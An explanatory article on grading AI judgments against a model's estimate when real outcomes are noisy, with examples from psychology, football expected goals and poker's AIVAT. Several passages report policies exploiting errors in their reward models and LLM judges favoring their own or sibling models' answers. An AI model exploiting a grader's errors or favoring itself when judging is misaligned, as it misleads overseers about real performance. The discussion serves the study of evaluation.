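# Grading AI judgments against a model's estimate when real outcomes are too noisy

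## Why outcomes are noisy and what an estimate can replace

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make many judgments whose results depend partly on chance. A patient can die after a sound medical recommendation, and a careless forecast can come true. People who grade or train these systems can score a judgment against what happened or against another model's estimate of what should have happened on average. The estimate varies less than the result and is usually available sooner, but it can be wrong, which makes the grade wrong too.

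A standard example from psychology shows how an outcome can mislead people judging a decision. A 55-year-old man cannot work because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave this case to 20 students, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one, and asked them to rate the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician had the same information in both versions. If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive surgery, operating adds 3.8 years on average (a 92% chance of 15 more years, against 10 without it), however this operation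 turns out.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even the 44 participants who said the outcome should not count rated the decision higher after a success.

This is outcome bias, but outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can reasonably lower our opinion of a decision when we do not know what the decision maker knew, and that a run of results can reveal unknown odds. For example, someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns about its share of red cards, while someone who already knows the deck is ordinary learns nothing about that share from the draws.

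AI agents are prone to a similar mistake. Many of them write short lessons from past runs and read these before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested agents on 256 synthetic tasks, each with two tools and a log of at least 180 runs per tool. One tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. Agents that read a lesson drawn from a chance failure of the better tool switched to the worse one 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. The effect was much weaker when the log included a statement that failures were independent of one another. This is reasonable, since without that statement a recent failure could be a sign of a fault. Six of the eleven models showed a clear effect, while any effect in the other five was under ten percentage points. Adding an instruction to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand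 reduced the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.5%.

### How many outcomes an estimate is worth

Outcome noise is the variation in results that remains when the situation and the decision are fixed. The expected outcome, μ, is the average result a decision would produce if the same situation were repeated many times. A fair grade should rest on μ, but nobody can observe it directly, so a reference model estimates it. In football, this might be an expected-goals model, which gives each shot a probability of scoring. In forecasting, a market price can supply the estimate. The estimate for a case is called the reference estimate, m, and its error is b = m − μ. Bias is the part of this error that does not average out over many cases.

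Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome. The sum of n independent outcomes has variance nσ², so their average has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n. This is the expected squared error of the average outcome as a measure of μ. A reference estimate that is off by the same amount b in every case has squared error b², however many cases the grade covers. Outcomes become the better measure once σ²/n falls below b², which happens when n exceeds σ²/b².

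Suppose a decision succeeds 30% of the time and the reference model estimates 35%. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of one outcome is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The squared bias of the model's estimate is 0.05² = 0.0025. Averaging real outcomes therefore gives the same expected squared error as the model's estimate at 0.21/0.0025 = 84 outcomes.

| Number of outcomes | Squared error of their average | Typical error (square root) | Squared error of the reference estimate |
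|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.14 | 0.0025 |
| 84 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.00021 | 0.014 | 0.0025 |

The break-even point depends heavily on the model's error, b. An error of 0.10 lowers it to 21 outcomes, and an error of 0.01 raises it to 2,100. An evaluator with a good model and a few dozen cases should probably use the model, while one with a crude model and thousands of results should count the results. But b is unknown until somebody compares the estimates with outcomes, and at 84 outcomes the noise in the average is still as large as the error the evaluator is trying to detect.

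In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) calculated how many human labels per item a panel of 32 language models can replace. They used three datasets of questions about what follows from a short text or best explains it. People disagree about such questions, so one person's label is a noisy sample of human opinion, and the standard was 100 human labels per item. They divided the noise in a single human label by the panel's squared error and found that the panel could replace 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 labels per item on the three datasets. They extrapolated that adding unlimited models of the same sort would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the models share many of their errors and averaging does not remove shared errors.

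However, most of the panel's error varied from item to item, and at most 11% of it was a constant bias in one direction. The varying error fully affects a verdict on a single item, but much of it cancels out in an average over a thousand items. A reference model that is poor for judging single items can therefore still be adequate for estimating averages.

### Three kinds of reference error

Evaluators often want to know which of two systems is better rather than how good either one is. Write A and B for the systems. The estimated gap between them is then

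m_A − m_B = (μ_A − μ_B) + (b_A − b_B).

If the reference model's estimates are 0.05 too high for both systems, the errors cancel and the estimated gap between them is exact. With pass/fail verdicts, a shared error can shrink the gap. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows this for language-model judges, which are models that grade other systems' work. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, whichever version of an agent produced it. The measured gap in success rate is then 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 of the true gap, so a true gap of ten points appears as a gap of seven with the same sign.

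A model's estimates can rank two systems in the wrong order if its error differs between them. Suppose system A truly succeeds 30% of the time and system B 33%. If the reference model is five points too high for A and two points too low for B, the estimates are 35% and 31%, and the worse system ranks first. Li looked for such differences by testing three judges on 20 pairs of successive coding-agent configurations, using 250 real software issues where running the tests supplied the outcome. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's error differed detectably between the two configurations. The judges also accepted more failed patches as the agents grew more capable, so the error changed with the capability the evaluation was meant to track. On a set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap by penalizing a procedural habit that the official reward ignored. Whether that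 reversal was the judge's error or a flaw in the reward depends on whether the habit matters to customers.

Similarity between a judge and the models it grades is one source of unequal error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, when grading factual answers, each judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer.

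Adding judges does not necessarily help. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes an analysis by the Arena team, which collects people's votes between pairs of AI responses. Twelve models judged 1,460 such pairs, and most favored their own responses and those of sibling models. When all twelve picked the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. One person's vote is a noisy outcome, so the disagreement reflects both the judges' errors and ordinary differences among people, and the judges' unanimity does not show how much comes from each.

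A trained system can learn to exploit errors in the reference model's estimates, even when those errors average out to zero. Suppose many options all succeed 30% of the time, and the reference estimates for them are scattered evenly between 0.25 and 0.35. A policy (a rule that turns situations into actions) trained to choose whatever the reference model scores highest will settle on the option at 0.35. This selection biases the grade upward, so it will show an improvement of 0.05 even though the real success rate is still 30%.

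Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, demonstrated this at a realistic scale. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no placement rule could raise expected employment. They then trained models on past placements and used the models' predictions both to choose new placements and to grade them. The grades showed gains of about 60%, although the true gain was zero and the models were accurate and well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies. Published studies of refugee matching had used the same kind of grading and reported gains of 22–75%. The simulation shows that this method could have produced those gains even if the true gains were zero, though it does not prove them false. The same team also surveyed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported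 improvements from optimized decisions, and found that 53 relied on a model's estimates to grade the decisions.

An estimate that is accurate on average can still mislead an optimizer, as a stylized example from Bastani and colleagues shows. The benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose up to 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin fits nearly all of this range well. An optimizer that relies on the line picks the maximum dose, where the line predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit but the real benefit is zero. A low average error over past cases is therefore weak evidence that the error will be small at the point an optimizer picks. In AI training, the harmful form of this process is called overoptimization.

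Some bias may still be worth accepting in exchange for less noise. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation* (Ting and Hung, 2025) models a product that changes through a long series of experiments, with each change adopted if its measured effect is statistically positive. A metric that shrinks every effect does no lasting harm if it shrinks the noise by more. A metric whose optimum is in the wrong place is more dangerous, because the final loss grows with the square of the displacement but only in proportion to the noise. A less noisy metric with a slightly misplaced optimum can still be worth using early on, but bias matters more as the product approaches its optimum. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reaches a compatible result for models that learn from imperfect labels, where noise slows learning but bias leads the model to learn the wrong function.

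### Substitution and correction

An evaluator can use a reference estimate in two ways. In substitution, the evaluator grades by the estimate alone and discards the realized outcome. Everything above about b² applies in full to this method. In correction, the evaluator keeps the realized outcomes and uses the estimate only to remove part of their noise.

Suppose 10,000 cases have a true average of 0.30, and a reference model's estimates are all 0.05 too high. Substituting the estimates for outcomes gives an average of 0.35. Now suppose outcomes exist for 200 of the cases, drawn at random, and 65 are successes, an average of 0.325. The model's estimates average 0.37 on those 200 cases and 0.35 on the whole set, which suggests that the draw favored easy cases by 0.02. Subtracting this from 0.325 gives 0.305. The model's constant error cancels because it is in both the 0.37 and the 0.35. Statisticians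 call an estimate used this way a control variate.

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that Meta uses to check such stand-in measures, gives the same calculation as a formula. It takes the average estimate over all cases, then adds the average outcome minus the average estimate on the cases with outcomes. Here that is 0.35 + (0.325 − 0.37) = 0.305. The paper also proves that this correction adds noise from the outcomes, so it reduces error on average only when the bias is larger than the standard error of the differences between outcome and estimate. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.028 with 200 outcomes, and correcting a bias of 0.05 is worthwhile. With 50 outcomes the standard error is 0.057, and the uncorrected estimate would be more accurate on average.

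Correction also needs outcomes from a representative set of cases, even when tens of thousands of outcomes are available. At Meta, experts reviewed about 42,000 accounts for scams, drawn from a queue that heavily overrepresented flagged content. The raw share of scams was 31.9%. Reweighting the accounts to resemble the whole platform lowered it to 3.0%, while applying the correction formula without reweighting gave 10.7%. (Meta altered its published figures somewhat for confidentiality.)

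### What to ask of a reference model

Three questions apply to any field that uses a model's estimate for grading. The first is how noisy the outcome is, which determines σ² and therefore how many results an evaluator would need to grade without the estimate. The second is where the reference model's errors come from. An error that all systems share may leave a ranking intact, while one that favors a particular style or provider may not, and training will reinforce any error that raises a system's grade. The third is whether anyone ever checks the estimates against fresh outcomes.

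The last question is partly practical, because real outcomes are often slow. A financial risk team at Meta had to wait more than 60 days to learn whether customers had paid, and wanted to use a model's prediction in experiments instead. Darmon and colleagues checked 27 comparisons from past experiments, and the predicted and eventual effects had the same direction in 23 of them. The team now uses the prediction to decide whether a change helps or hurts, and still waits for the real payments when it needs the size of the effect. In two of the six applications the paper describes, the checks led Meta to reject every candidate measure.

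Old outcomes provide only a limited check on a language-model judge. A common safeguard is to have the judge periodically regrade a fixed set of human-labelled outputs. As Li points out, this can reveal a change in the judge, but it cannot reveal an error that arises only on a new agent's outputs, because the fixed set contains none of them.

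## Football: expected goals in place of goals

A football match usually has two or three goals, and about one shot in ten scores. A team can create the better chances and still lose, so the score is a noisy measure of how well it attacked. Expected goals, or xG, is the usual remedy. A model estimates each shot's probability of becoming a goal, and analysts add up these probabilities instead of counting goals.

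The model is a classifier trained on past shots, each labelled as a goal or a miss. *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* (Davis and Robberechts, 2024) builds a simple one from 43,110 open-play shots in the 2015/16 season of Europe's five biggest leagues. Its inputs are the shot's location, its distance and angle to the goal, and the body part the player used. The model multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weight on headers is −1.295, so a header has about 27% of the odds of a kicked shot from the same place. Other models use more detail, such as the one in *A Goal Scoring Probability Model for Shots* (Anzer and Bauer, 2021), which was trained on 105,627 shots from the German Bundesliga, with tracking data on the players' positions.

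An xG of 0.13 means that 100 repeats of the same shot should yield 13 goals, as *Measuring Football Players' On-the-ball Contributions From Passes During Games* (2018) explains. xG therefore estimates the shot's expected outcome, μ, and summing xG instead of goals substitutes these estimates for the actual outcomes.

A team's total expected goals (xG) is steadier than its goal count because it leaves out the luck of each shot. A shot with scoring probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the goal count, but it adds the same xG whether or not it goes in. In simulations by Davis and Robberechts, 100 typical shots total about 9.5 xG, and an average finisher's goals from them have a standard deviation of 2.8. If two teams each had those chances, their xG totals would be equal, but the difference between their goal counts would have a standard deviation of 3.9 from luck alone.

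### Goals above expectation

Analysts also use xG to judge finishing, the skill of turning chances into goals. A player's goals above expectation (GAX) is the sum over all of the player's shots of

GAX = Σ (Gᵢ − xGᵢ),

where Gᵢ is 1 for a goal and 0 for a miss. Someone who scores 15 goals from chances worth 12 has a GAX of +3. Subtracting xG removes the advantage of having easier chances, but the luck of each shot stays in.

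To see how much luck remains, Davis and Robberechts drew shots from the real distribution of locations and raised each shot's scoring probability by a fixed percentage to represent a better finisher. They then randomly simulated which shots scored and compared the goals with the original xG, repeating each setting 10,000 times. The highest skill level was 25% better than average, roughly the margin by which Lionel Messi has beaten his xG over his career. The table gives the mean GAX and its standard deviation for some settings.

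| Finishing skill above average | 50 shots | 100 shots | 150 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.02 ± 1.97 | −0.06 ± 2.78 | 0.01 ± 3.43 |
| 10% | 0.48 ± 2.03 | 0.93 ± 2.87 | 1.48 ± 3.55 |
| 25% | 1.22 ± 2.14 | 2.38 ± 3.00 | 3.70 ± 3.73 |

Even for a finisher of Messi's standard who takes 150 shots, the standard deviation of goals minus expected goals (xG) is as large as the mean. With 100 shots a season, such a player has a 70.0% chance of beating xG in at least four out of five seasons, which implies a chance of about 29% of doing so in all five. The chance of beating xG in at least four out of five seasons is 41.6% for a player who finishes 10% better than average and takes 125 shots a season, and 19% for a player with an even chance each season.

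The mean grows in proportion to the number of shots, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. At the 25% skill level, the mean therefore reaches twice the standard deviation after about 640 shots, which takes more than six seasons at 100 shots a season. Only 9% of players who take any shots in the five leagues take more than 50 in a season, and a player's finishing may well change over six years.

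A few unusual shots can also change the total a lot. Riyad Mahrez scored 14.61 more goals than his xG over five Premier League seasons, but the gap fell to 9.03 when Davis and Robberechts removed 17 deflected shots from his 289.

### Whose shots train the model

More shots would reduce this noise, but they would not remove a bias in GAX. The measure is valid only if xG is an average player's chance of scoring. Training gives every shot equal weight, and good finishers take more shots, so the data reflect better finishing than the average player's. Because the model has no input for the shooter's skill, it gives chances a higher xG than they would have for an average player. Subtracting this higher xG makes strong finishers look closer to average than they are.

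Suppose 90 ordinary players take 20 shots each and score from 10% of them, while ten excellent players take 100 similar shots each and score from 12.5%. The average player's scoring rate is 10.25%, but 10.9% of all shots go in because the excellent players take over a third of them. An excellent player's 12.5 goals are 2.25 more than an average player would score from the same 100 shots, but a model trained on all the shots would predict 10.9 goals, which reduces the surplus to 1.6.

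The pattern this argument depends on appears in real shots. Davis and Robberechts grouped players into frequent, medium and infrequent shooters. At every distance, frequent shooters converted the largest share of their chances and infrequent shooters the smallest, for both kicked shots and headers.

They then tested the effect on Messi's figure. They trained an xG model without his shots, added simulated shots by above-average finishers, and retrained it 100 times for each setting. Adding 4,000 shots by a finisher 25% better than average, a little under a tenth of the enlarged training set, lowered his career GAX from 127.6 to 120.8, even though his own shots and goals were unchanged.

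To reduce the bias, Davis and Robberechts used multicalibration, a method from research on fairness in AI. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of several groups as well as overall. Their groups were nine combinations of playing position and shooting frequency. Each shot then has nine estimates, one for each kind of player who might have taken it. Averaging these, weighted by the number of players in each group rather than the number of shots they took, comes closer to the estimate for an average player.

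Messi scored 375 goals from 1,862 open-play shots in the data. The standard model valued those shots at 247.43 xG and the player-weighted one at 225.01, so his GAX rose from 127.57 to 149.99. When the comparison group was only attackers who shoot often, the shots were worth 274.3 xG and his GAX was about 101. Because GAX depends on the comparison group, an analyst has to choose the group before interpreting the number. The groups are also only proxies for skill. Defenders may convert fewer chances partly because they shoot through crowds of players, which the simple model does not record.

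The recalibration barely changed the ranking of players. Among those with at least five goals in the 2015/16 Premier League, Sergio Agüero, Mahrez, Harry Kane and Jamie Vardy were the top four under both versions. Switching to a different xG model changed the ranking much more. Kane's GAX was 4.95 under the simple model and 2.29 under a model sold by the data company StatsBomb that also uses the positions of the goalkeeper and defenders. He drops from third to 18th among the 25 players that Davis and Robberechts list. The more detailed model may measure his chances better, or, as they warn, its xG values may include more of the good finishers' skill.

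Bajons and Kook (2025), in *Rethinking player evaluation in sports*, offer a different repair. They add a second model that estimates f, the probability that a given player would be the one taking a particular shot. Their residualized GAX is

rGAX = Σ (Gⱼ − xGⱼ)(Xⱼ − fⱼ),

summed over everyone's shots, where Xⱼ is 1 if the player took shot j and 0 otherwise. If xG is too high by b for some type of shot, the error contributes −b times the sum of X − f over those shots. That sum is close to zero when f is accurate, so most of the error cancels. Ordinary GAX has no such protection, even though it also keeps the real goals.

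Bajons and Kook trained one xG model on data with a large surplus of Messi's shots and another only on players with 30 shots or fewer. Players' GAX changed markedly between the two models, while their rGAX changed less. The method still compares a player with others weighted by how often they take similar shots, so frequent shooters still set much of the standard. Its confidence intervals show how little one season can establish. Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo both ranked in the top 60 of 728 players in 2015/16, but neither player's score was significantly above zero.

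### What xG can and cannot grade

To judge how good a team's chances were, an analyst wants a model that matches the shots people actually take. Mahmudlu, Karakuş and colleagues (2025), in *What If They Took the Shot?*, trained models on shots up to February 2016 and tested them on 10,447 later ones. Their main model predicted a scoring rate of 9.67%, and the actual rate was 10.18%. With a bias that small, the break-even formula implies that a team would need about 3,000 shots, more than six seasons' worth, before its goals measured the quality of its chances better than the model did.

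The bias can be larger for particular teams. According to *Expected goals in football*, models that use little beyond distance, angle and shot type predict poorly for teams well above or below average. Their estimates are therefore more reliable for comparing two average teams than for comparing a champion with a relegation candidate.

Judging finishing is much harder because the skill is measured as a small difference between two large numbers, goals and xG. The recalibration lowered Messi's xG by 9% but raised his GAX by almost 18%. For a player close to average, a 9% error in xG could change the sign of GAX. The true differences between players are also small. When Mahmudlu and colleagues added the shooter's identity to their model, its log loss, a measure of forecast error, fell only from 0.26687 to 0.26677. Their estimated difference between Vardy and Olivier Giroud on identical chances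 was small relative to its uncertainty.

Giving an xG model the shooter's ability can improve its forecasts but make it a worse benchmark for players. *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) describes an xG model that omits ability ratings because its output is the target for rating players, and including them would create a feedback loop. Even without the ratings, the training data still reflects skill because skill affects which shots become goals, just as the records used to train medical risk models reflect the effects of treatment.

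### AI systems trained on expected value

Shots are less than 1% of the actions in a match. Possession-value models extend the idea of xG to passes, dribbles and tackles by estimating how each one changes a team's chances of scoring and conceding. Many learn from xG rather than goals. Hudl's *Introducing On-Ball Value (OBV)* explains that this reduces the variance of the training labels, so the same amount of data produces a more accurate model. However, the labels then include the xG model's errors, which more data of the same kind will not remove.

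Hudl also had to keep team strength out of the values, so it left out information about how long a spell of possession had lasted. Strong teams have longer spells, and a model with that information would overvalue passes made late in them.

Some reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, use possession value as the reward when an attack doesn't lead to a goal. *Does 3D Pose Improve Action Valuation in Football?* (Umemoto, Ide and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way. An attack earns 1 for a goal and −1 if the opponents score on their next attack. Every other attack earns an estimate based on where it ended. Umemoto and colleagues checked the model's action values against these same returns, so for most attacks they were comparing the values with an estimate. They also compared the values of shots with xG, which is another model. They point out that neither check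 validates the value of an action that nobody took, which a coach looking for a better option would need.

Systems that propose new tactics face this problem because nobody has played the positions they suggest. TacticAI, which Google DeepMind developed with Liverpool FC, rearranges players at corner kicks. *TacticAI* (Wang, Veličković and colleagues, 2023) first scored these proposals with the system's own shot predictor. Adjusting the defenders lowered the average predicted probability of a shot from 0.75 to 0.69, and adjusting the attackers raised it from 0.18 to 0.31.

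A separate classifier could not tell the proposed positions from real ones better than chance. Five Liverpool experts (three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant) then rated 50 proposals, and the majority preferred the new arrangement in 45 of them. The experts' opinions are useful evidence because they are independent of the shot predictor, but they are still forecasts. None of these checks counted shots from corners that a team had played in the suggested way.

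TacticAI's generator learned to reproduce real corners, both those that led to a shot and those that didn't, so it was not trained directly to raise the predictor's score. *Maximising the Set-Piece Return* (Groom, Groom and colleagues, 2026) did train a policy to raise a model's score. The policy moves attackers before a corner, and its reward is the increase in shot probability according to a fixed model. On 645 later corners, the policy raised the model's estimate by 0.068 on average and found an improvement in over 99% of cases. Because the same model was used to grade the policy, testing on new corners shows whether the policy generalizes, but not whether the model is right about the positions the policy chooses.

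The reward probably contains some errors. One part of it predicts who will touch the ball first. *A Machine Learning Framework for Off Ball Defensive Role and Performance Evaluation* (Groom, Belo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on real corners, the correct player was among the model's top three choices 48.07% of the time. Eight analysts at Nottingham Forest managed 23.75% on a sample of 30 corners, so the model did much better than the analysts but was still wrong more than half the time. The reward also assumes that defenders stay where they are when the attackers move.

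The policy may be exploiting the reward when it favors fast runs into open space over blocking moves, in which one attacker obstructs a defender to free a teammate. Groom and colleagues suspect it does this because the reward model receives only a single frame and cannot reliably recognize a coordinated block. They did limit how far and how fast players could move, which keeps the policy away from physically absurd positions where the model's estimates would be worthless.

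Open play is harder to test, since one change alters everything that follows. *TacEleven* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) generated sequences of passes and runs and scored them with xG and two measures of threat and space. In a questionnaire, 36 people, including coaches and analysts from the French club AJ Auxerre, rated 52.5% of the multi-step tactics as usable in elite football.

A trial of corners in real matches would be slow but possible. In TacticAI's data, 24% of corners led to a shot. If Groom and colleagues' policy really raised that rate by 6.8 percentage points, a team would need about 340 corners with the new positions and 340 without them before the difference reached twice its standard error. At five corners a match, this would take one club more than three league seasons, though several clubs could pool their results. A trial that counted goals instead of shots would take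 far longer.

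## Poker: using an estimate to remove luck without adding bias

Between April 24 and May 8, 2015, four top professionals played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. In this form of poker, each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The humans won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind, here 100 chips, is the larger of two forced bets that open each hand. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) that the result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level.

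If the test was two-sided, the standard error was about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider a winning margin of that size sizable. So even after 80,000 hands, the typical error from luck was about as large as that margin.

The organizers had already removed some luck by dealing every hand twice. One professional played it against Claudico, while a partner in another room played it with the cards reversed. Suppose a human with two aces wins $5,000 from the program's two kings, and the program, given the same aces, wins $10,000 from the partner's kings. The program does better overall, although the first hand alone suggests the opposite. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls the improvement modest and points out that each pair of hands yields only one measurement.

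Football analysts substitute xG for goals, while poker researchers use an estimate to correct the number of chips players actually won. They can prove that this correction adds no bias because they know the exact odds of every card.

### Subtracting a quantity with a known average

Let v be the result of a hand and w another quantity from the same hand whose average, E[w], is known. For any fixed number c, the corrected result is

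v̂ = v − c(w − E[w]).

The term in brackets averages zero, so v̂ has the same average as v. Reinforcement learning relies on the same fact when it subtracts a baseline from a reward. The variance does change:

Var(v̂) = Var(v) + c² Var(w) − 2c Cov(v, w).

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best choice, c* = Cov(v, w)/Var(w). Putting this back into the formula leaves

Var(v̂) = (1 − ρ²) Var(v),

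where ρ is the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. A correlation of 0.95 removes about 90%, so a tenth as many hands give the same precision. A badly chosen c can make things worse, since any value beyond twice c* adds noise. It still adds no bias.

The control variate w can therefore be an inaccurate estimate of v, as long as it correlates with v and its average is correct.

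### How AIVAT corrects a hand

In poker, w comes from a value function, a reference model that estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from a given point in a hand. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) built the best-known method, AIVAT (the action-informed value assessment tool), from two older techniques. One of these, MIVAT, corrects for the luck of the cards. MIVAT generalized an earlier tool, DIVAT, which needed a full strategy for every player to produce its values.

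A simplified hand shows how the card correction works. A program has four hearts and needs a fifth, with one card to come. Suppose the chance of a heart is 20%. The program wins 100 chips if the card is a heart and loses 50 if it isn't, so its expected outcome is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20 chips.

A rough value function might put the hand at +70 after a heart and −30 after any other card. Its average before the card is dealt is 0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 30 = −10. The correction is this average minus the estimate for the card that came. After a heart it is −10 − 70 = −80, which turns the win of 100 into 20. After any other card it is −10 + 30 = 20, which turns the loss of 50 into a loss of 30. The average corrected result is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 30 = −20, which is the true figure. An evaluator who used the value function's average instead would have reported −10.

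| Value estimates (heart / no heart) | Result after a heart | Result after no heart | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | −50 | −20 | 60 |
| Exact (100 / −50) | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Rough (70 / −30) | 20 | −30 | −20 | 20 |
| Backwards (−30 / 70) | 180 | −70 | −20 | 100 |

The average is −20 in every row, even when the value function has the situation backwards, because bad estimates reduce precision but don't add bias. If card a comes with probability p(a) and the value function gives it u(a), the correction is Σ p(a)u(a) − u(card that came). On average, u(card that came) also equals Σ p(a)u(a), so the correction averages zero for any u. This holds at each point in the hand, given everything that happened before it, so the sum of all the corrections averages zero too.

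AIVAT extends this to players' decisions. Good poker requires randomness, such as bluffing with some hands part of the time, and a bluff can come at a lucky or unlucky moment. If we know the probability that a program bets in some position, such as 30%, AIVAT corrects for the luck in that choice the same way it corrects for the luck of the cards. It doesn't correct for the choices of a player whose strategy is unknown.

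The other older technique, called imaginary observations, relies on players not seeing each other's cards. Burch and colleagues illustrate it with a hand of Leduc hold'em, a toy game with one private card per player and one shared card. Player 1 has a queen, player 2 a king, and the shared card is a jack. Player 1 calls a raise and loses 5 chips. But player 2 would have bet the same way if player 1 had held the other jack, which would have made a pair and won. AIVAT therefore starts from the average result over all the cards player 1 could have held, weighted by how likely player 1's strategy was to reach that point with each.

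### How much luck the corrections remove

Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands of no-limit hold'em that a program played against itself. The last column below is the squared ratio of the standard deviations, which is the number of uncorrected hands needed to match the precision of one corrected hand.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Uncorrected hands per corrected hand |
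|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.962 | 1 |
| MIVAT (cards only) | 21.293 | 1.5 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.073 | 2.6 |
| AIVAT | 8.095 | 10.3 |

The big blind was 2 chips in this test, so the luck in a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. An evaluator counting chips would need about 270,000 hands for an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 26,000 using AIVAT. The value function was crude, since it came from a simplified game that did not distinguish between most card situations. The number of hands needed still fell about tenfold when the opponent was a much stronger program.

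AIVAT removes less noise when the value function fits the opponent badly. In Leduc hold'em, AIVAT with a value function based on near-perfect play removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players played that way. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, it removed between 48% and 75%, depending on whose strategies it used. Using both players' strategies left more noise than using only the good player's, probably because the value function was so wrong about the random player's choices that correcting for them added noise, as in the last row of the card example. The AIVAT averages stayed close to the true value of 0.694 chips per hand. Over 100,000 hands, the three versions gave 0.687, 0.691 and 0.696, while counting chips gave 0.717.

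A better value function removes more of the luck. DeepStack, a program that combines search with neural networks, played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016. It won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% interval of ±22. With AIVAT's corrections, the estimate was 48.6 and the interval narrowed to ±4. Moravčík and colleagues based the corrections on DeepStack's own value function, so the program helped grade itself. That is harmless here because errors in its values could only widen the interval, whereas grading a football corner-kick policy with its own reward model made the result hard to trust.

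The narrower interval also made it possible to assess DeepStack's results against individual opponents. Eleven professionals completed 3,000 hands each. Over that many hands, raw results would have an interval of about ±85. With AIVAT, DeepStack had a statistically significant lead over ten of them.

Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13, according to Carnegie Mellon University. It lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands in actual chips, with a standard error of 8.8. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that AIVAT's correction for luck changed this to a gain of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5.

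Brown and Sandholm concluded in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus was stronger than top professionals. Facebook, which helped develop Pluribus, announced that it would have won about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. With a big blind of 100 chips, that matches the corrected figure, not the raw result. The two figures differ by 1.3 times the standard error of the raw result, so luck can easily account for the difference. The evidence for a win is moderate, though, because the corrected gain is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which passes a one-sided test at the 5% level and narrowly fails a two-sided one.

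*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) graded 14 language models this way. Each played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over the cards its opponent could have held reduced this to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for luck in the cards and 13.77 for luck in GTO Wizard AI's choices left a loss of 17.84, with a standard error of 3.71. Claude Opus 4.6 also went from a large win to a large loss. These were the only two models ahead in chips, and both would have appeared to beat a far stronger program if judged by raw results.

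GPT-5.4's hands cost $1,915. Provost and colleagues estimate that AIVAT gives a tenfold saving, so the same precision without it would have cost about $19,000. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models in complete poker games, reports a larger saving, about thirtyfold. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) found a median saving of 54-fold across 15 language-model agents, with a range from 24 to 86.

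All of these corrections make the estimate of how much a player wins on average against a particular opponent more precise. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but an opponent who noticed the pattern would win every time. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark doesn't measure this kind of predictability. Provost and colleagues suspect that the language models are easy to exploit because they vary their play too little.

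### What the guarantee requires

The proof holds only if the probabilities are correct at every point where AIVAT makes a correction. Suppose the chance of a heart in the example were really 25%, but the evaluator still used 20%. The true average would be −12.5 chips, but the correction would average −5 instead of zero, so the corrected results would average −17.5. Playing more hands would not remove this bias. In poker, the odds are known because the deck is shuffled, but the residual method for rating football finishers must estimate from data how likely each player was to take a shot.

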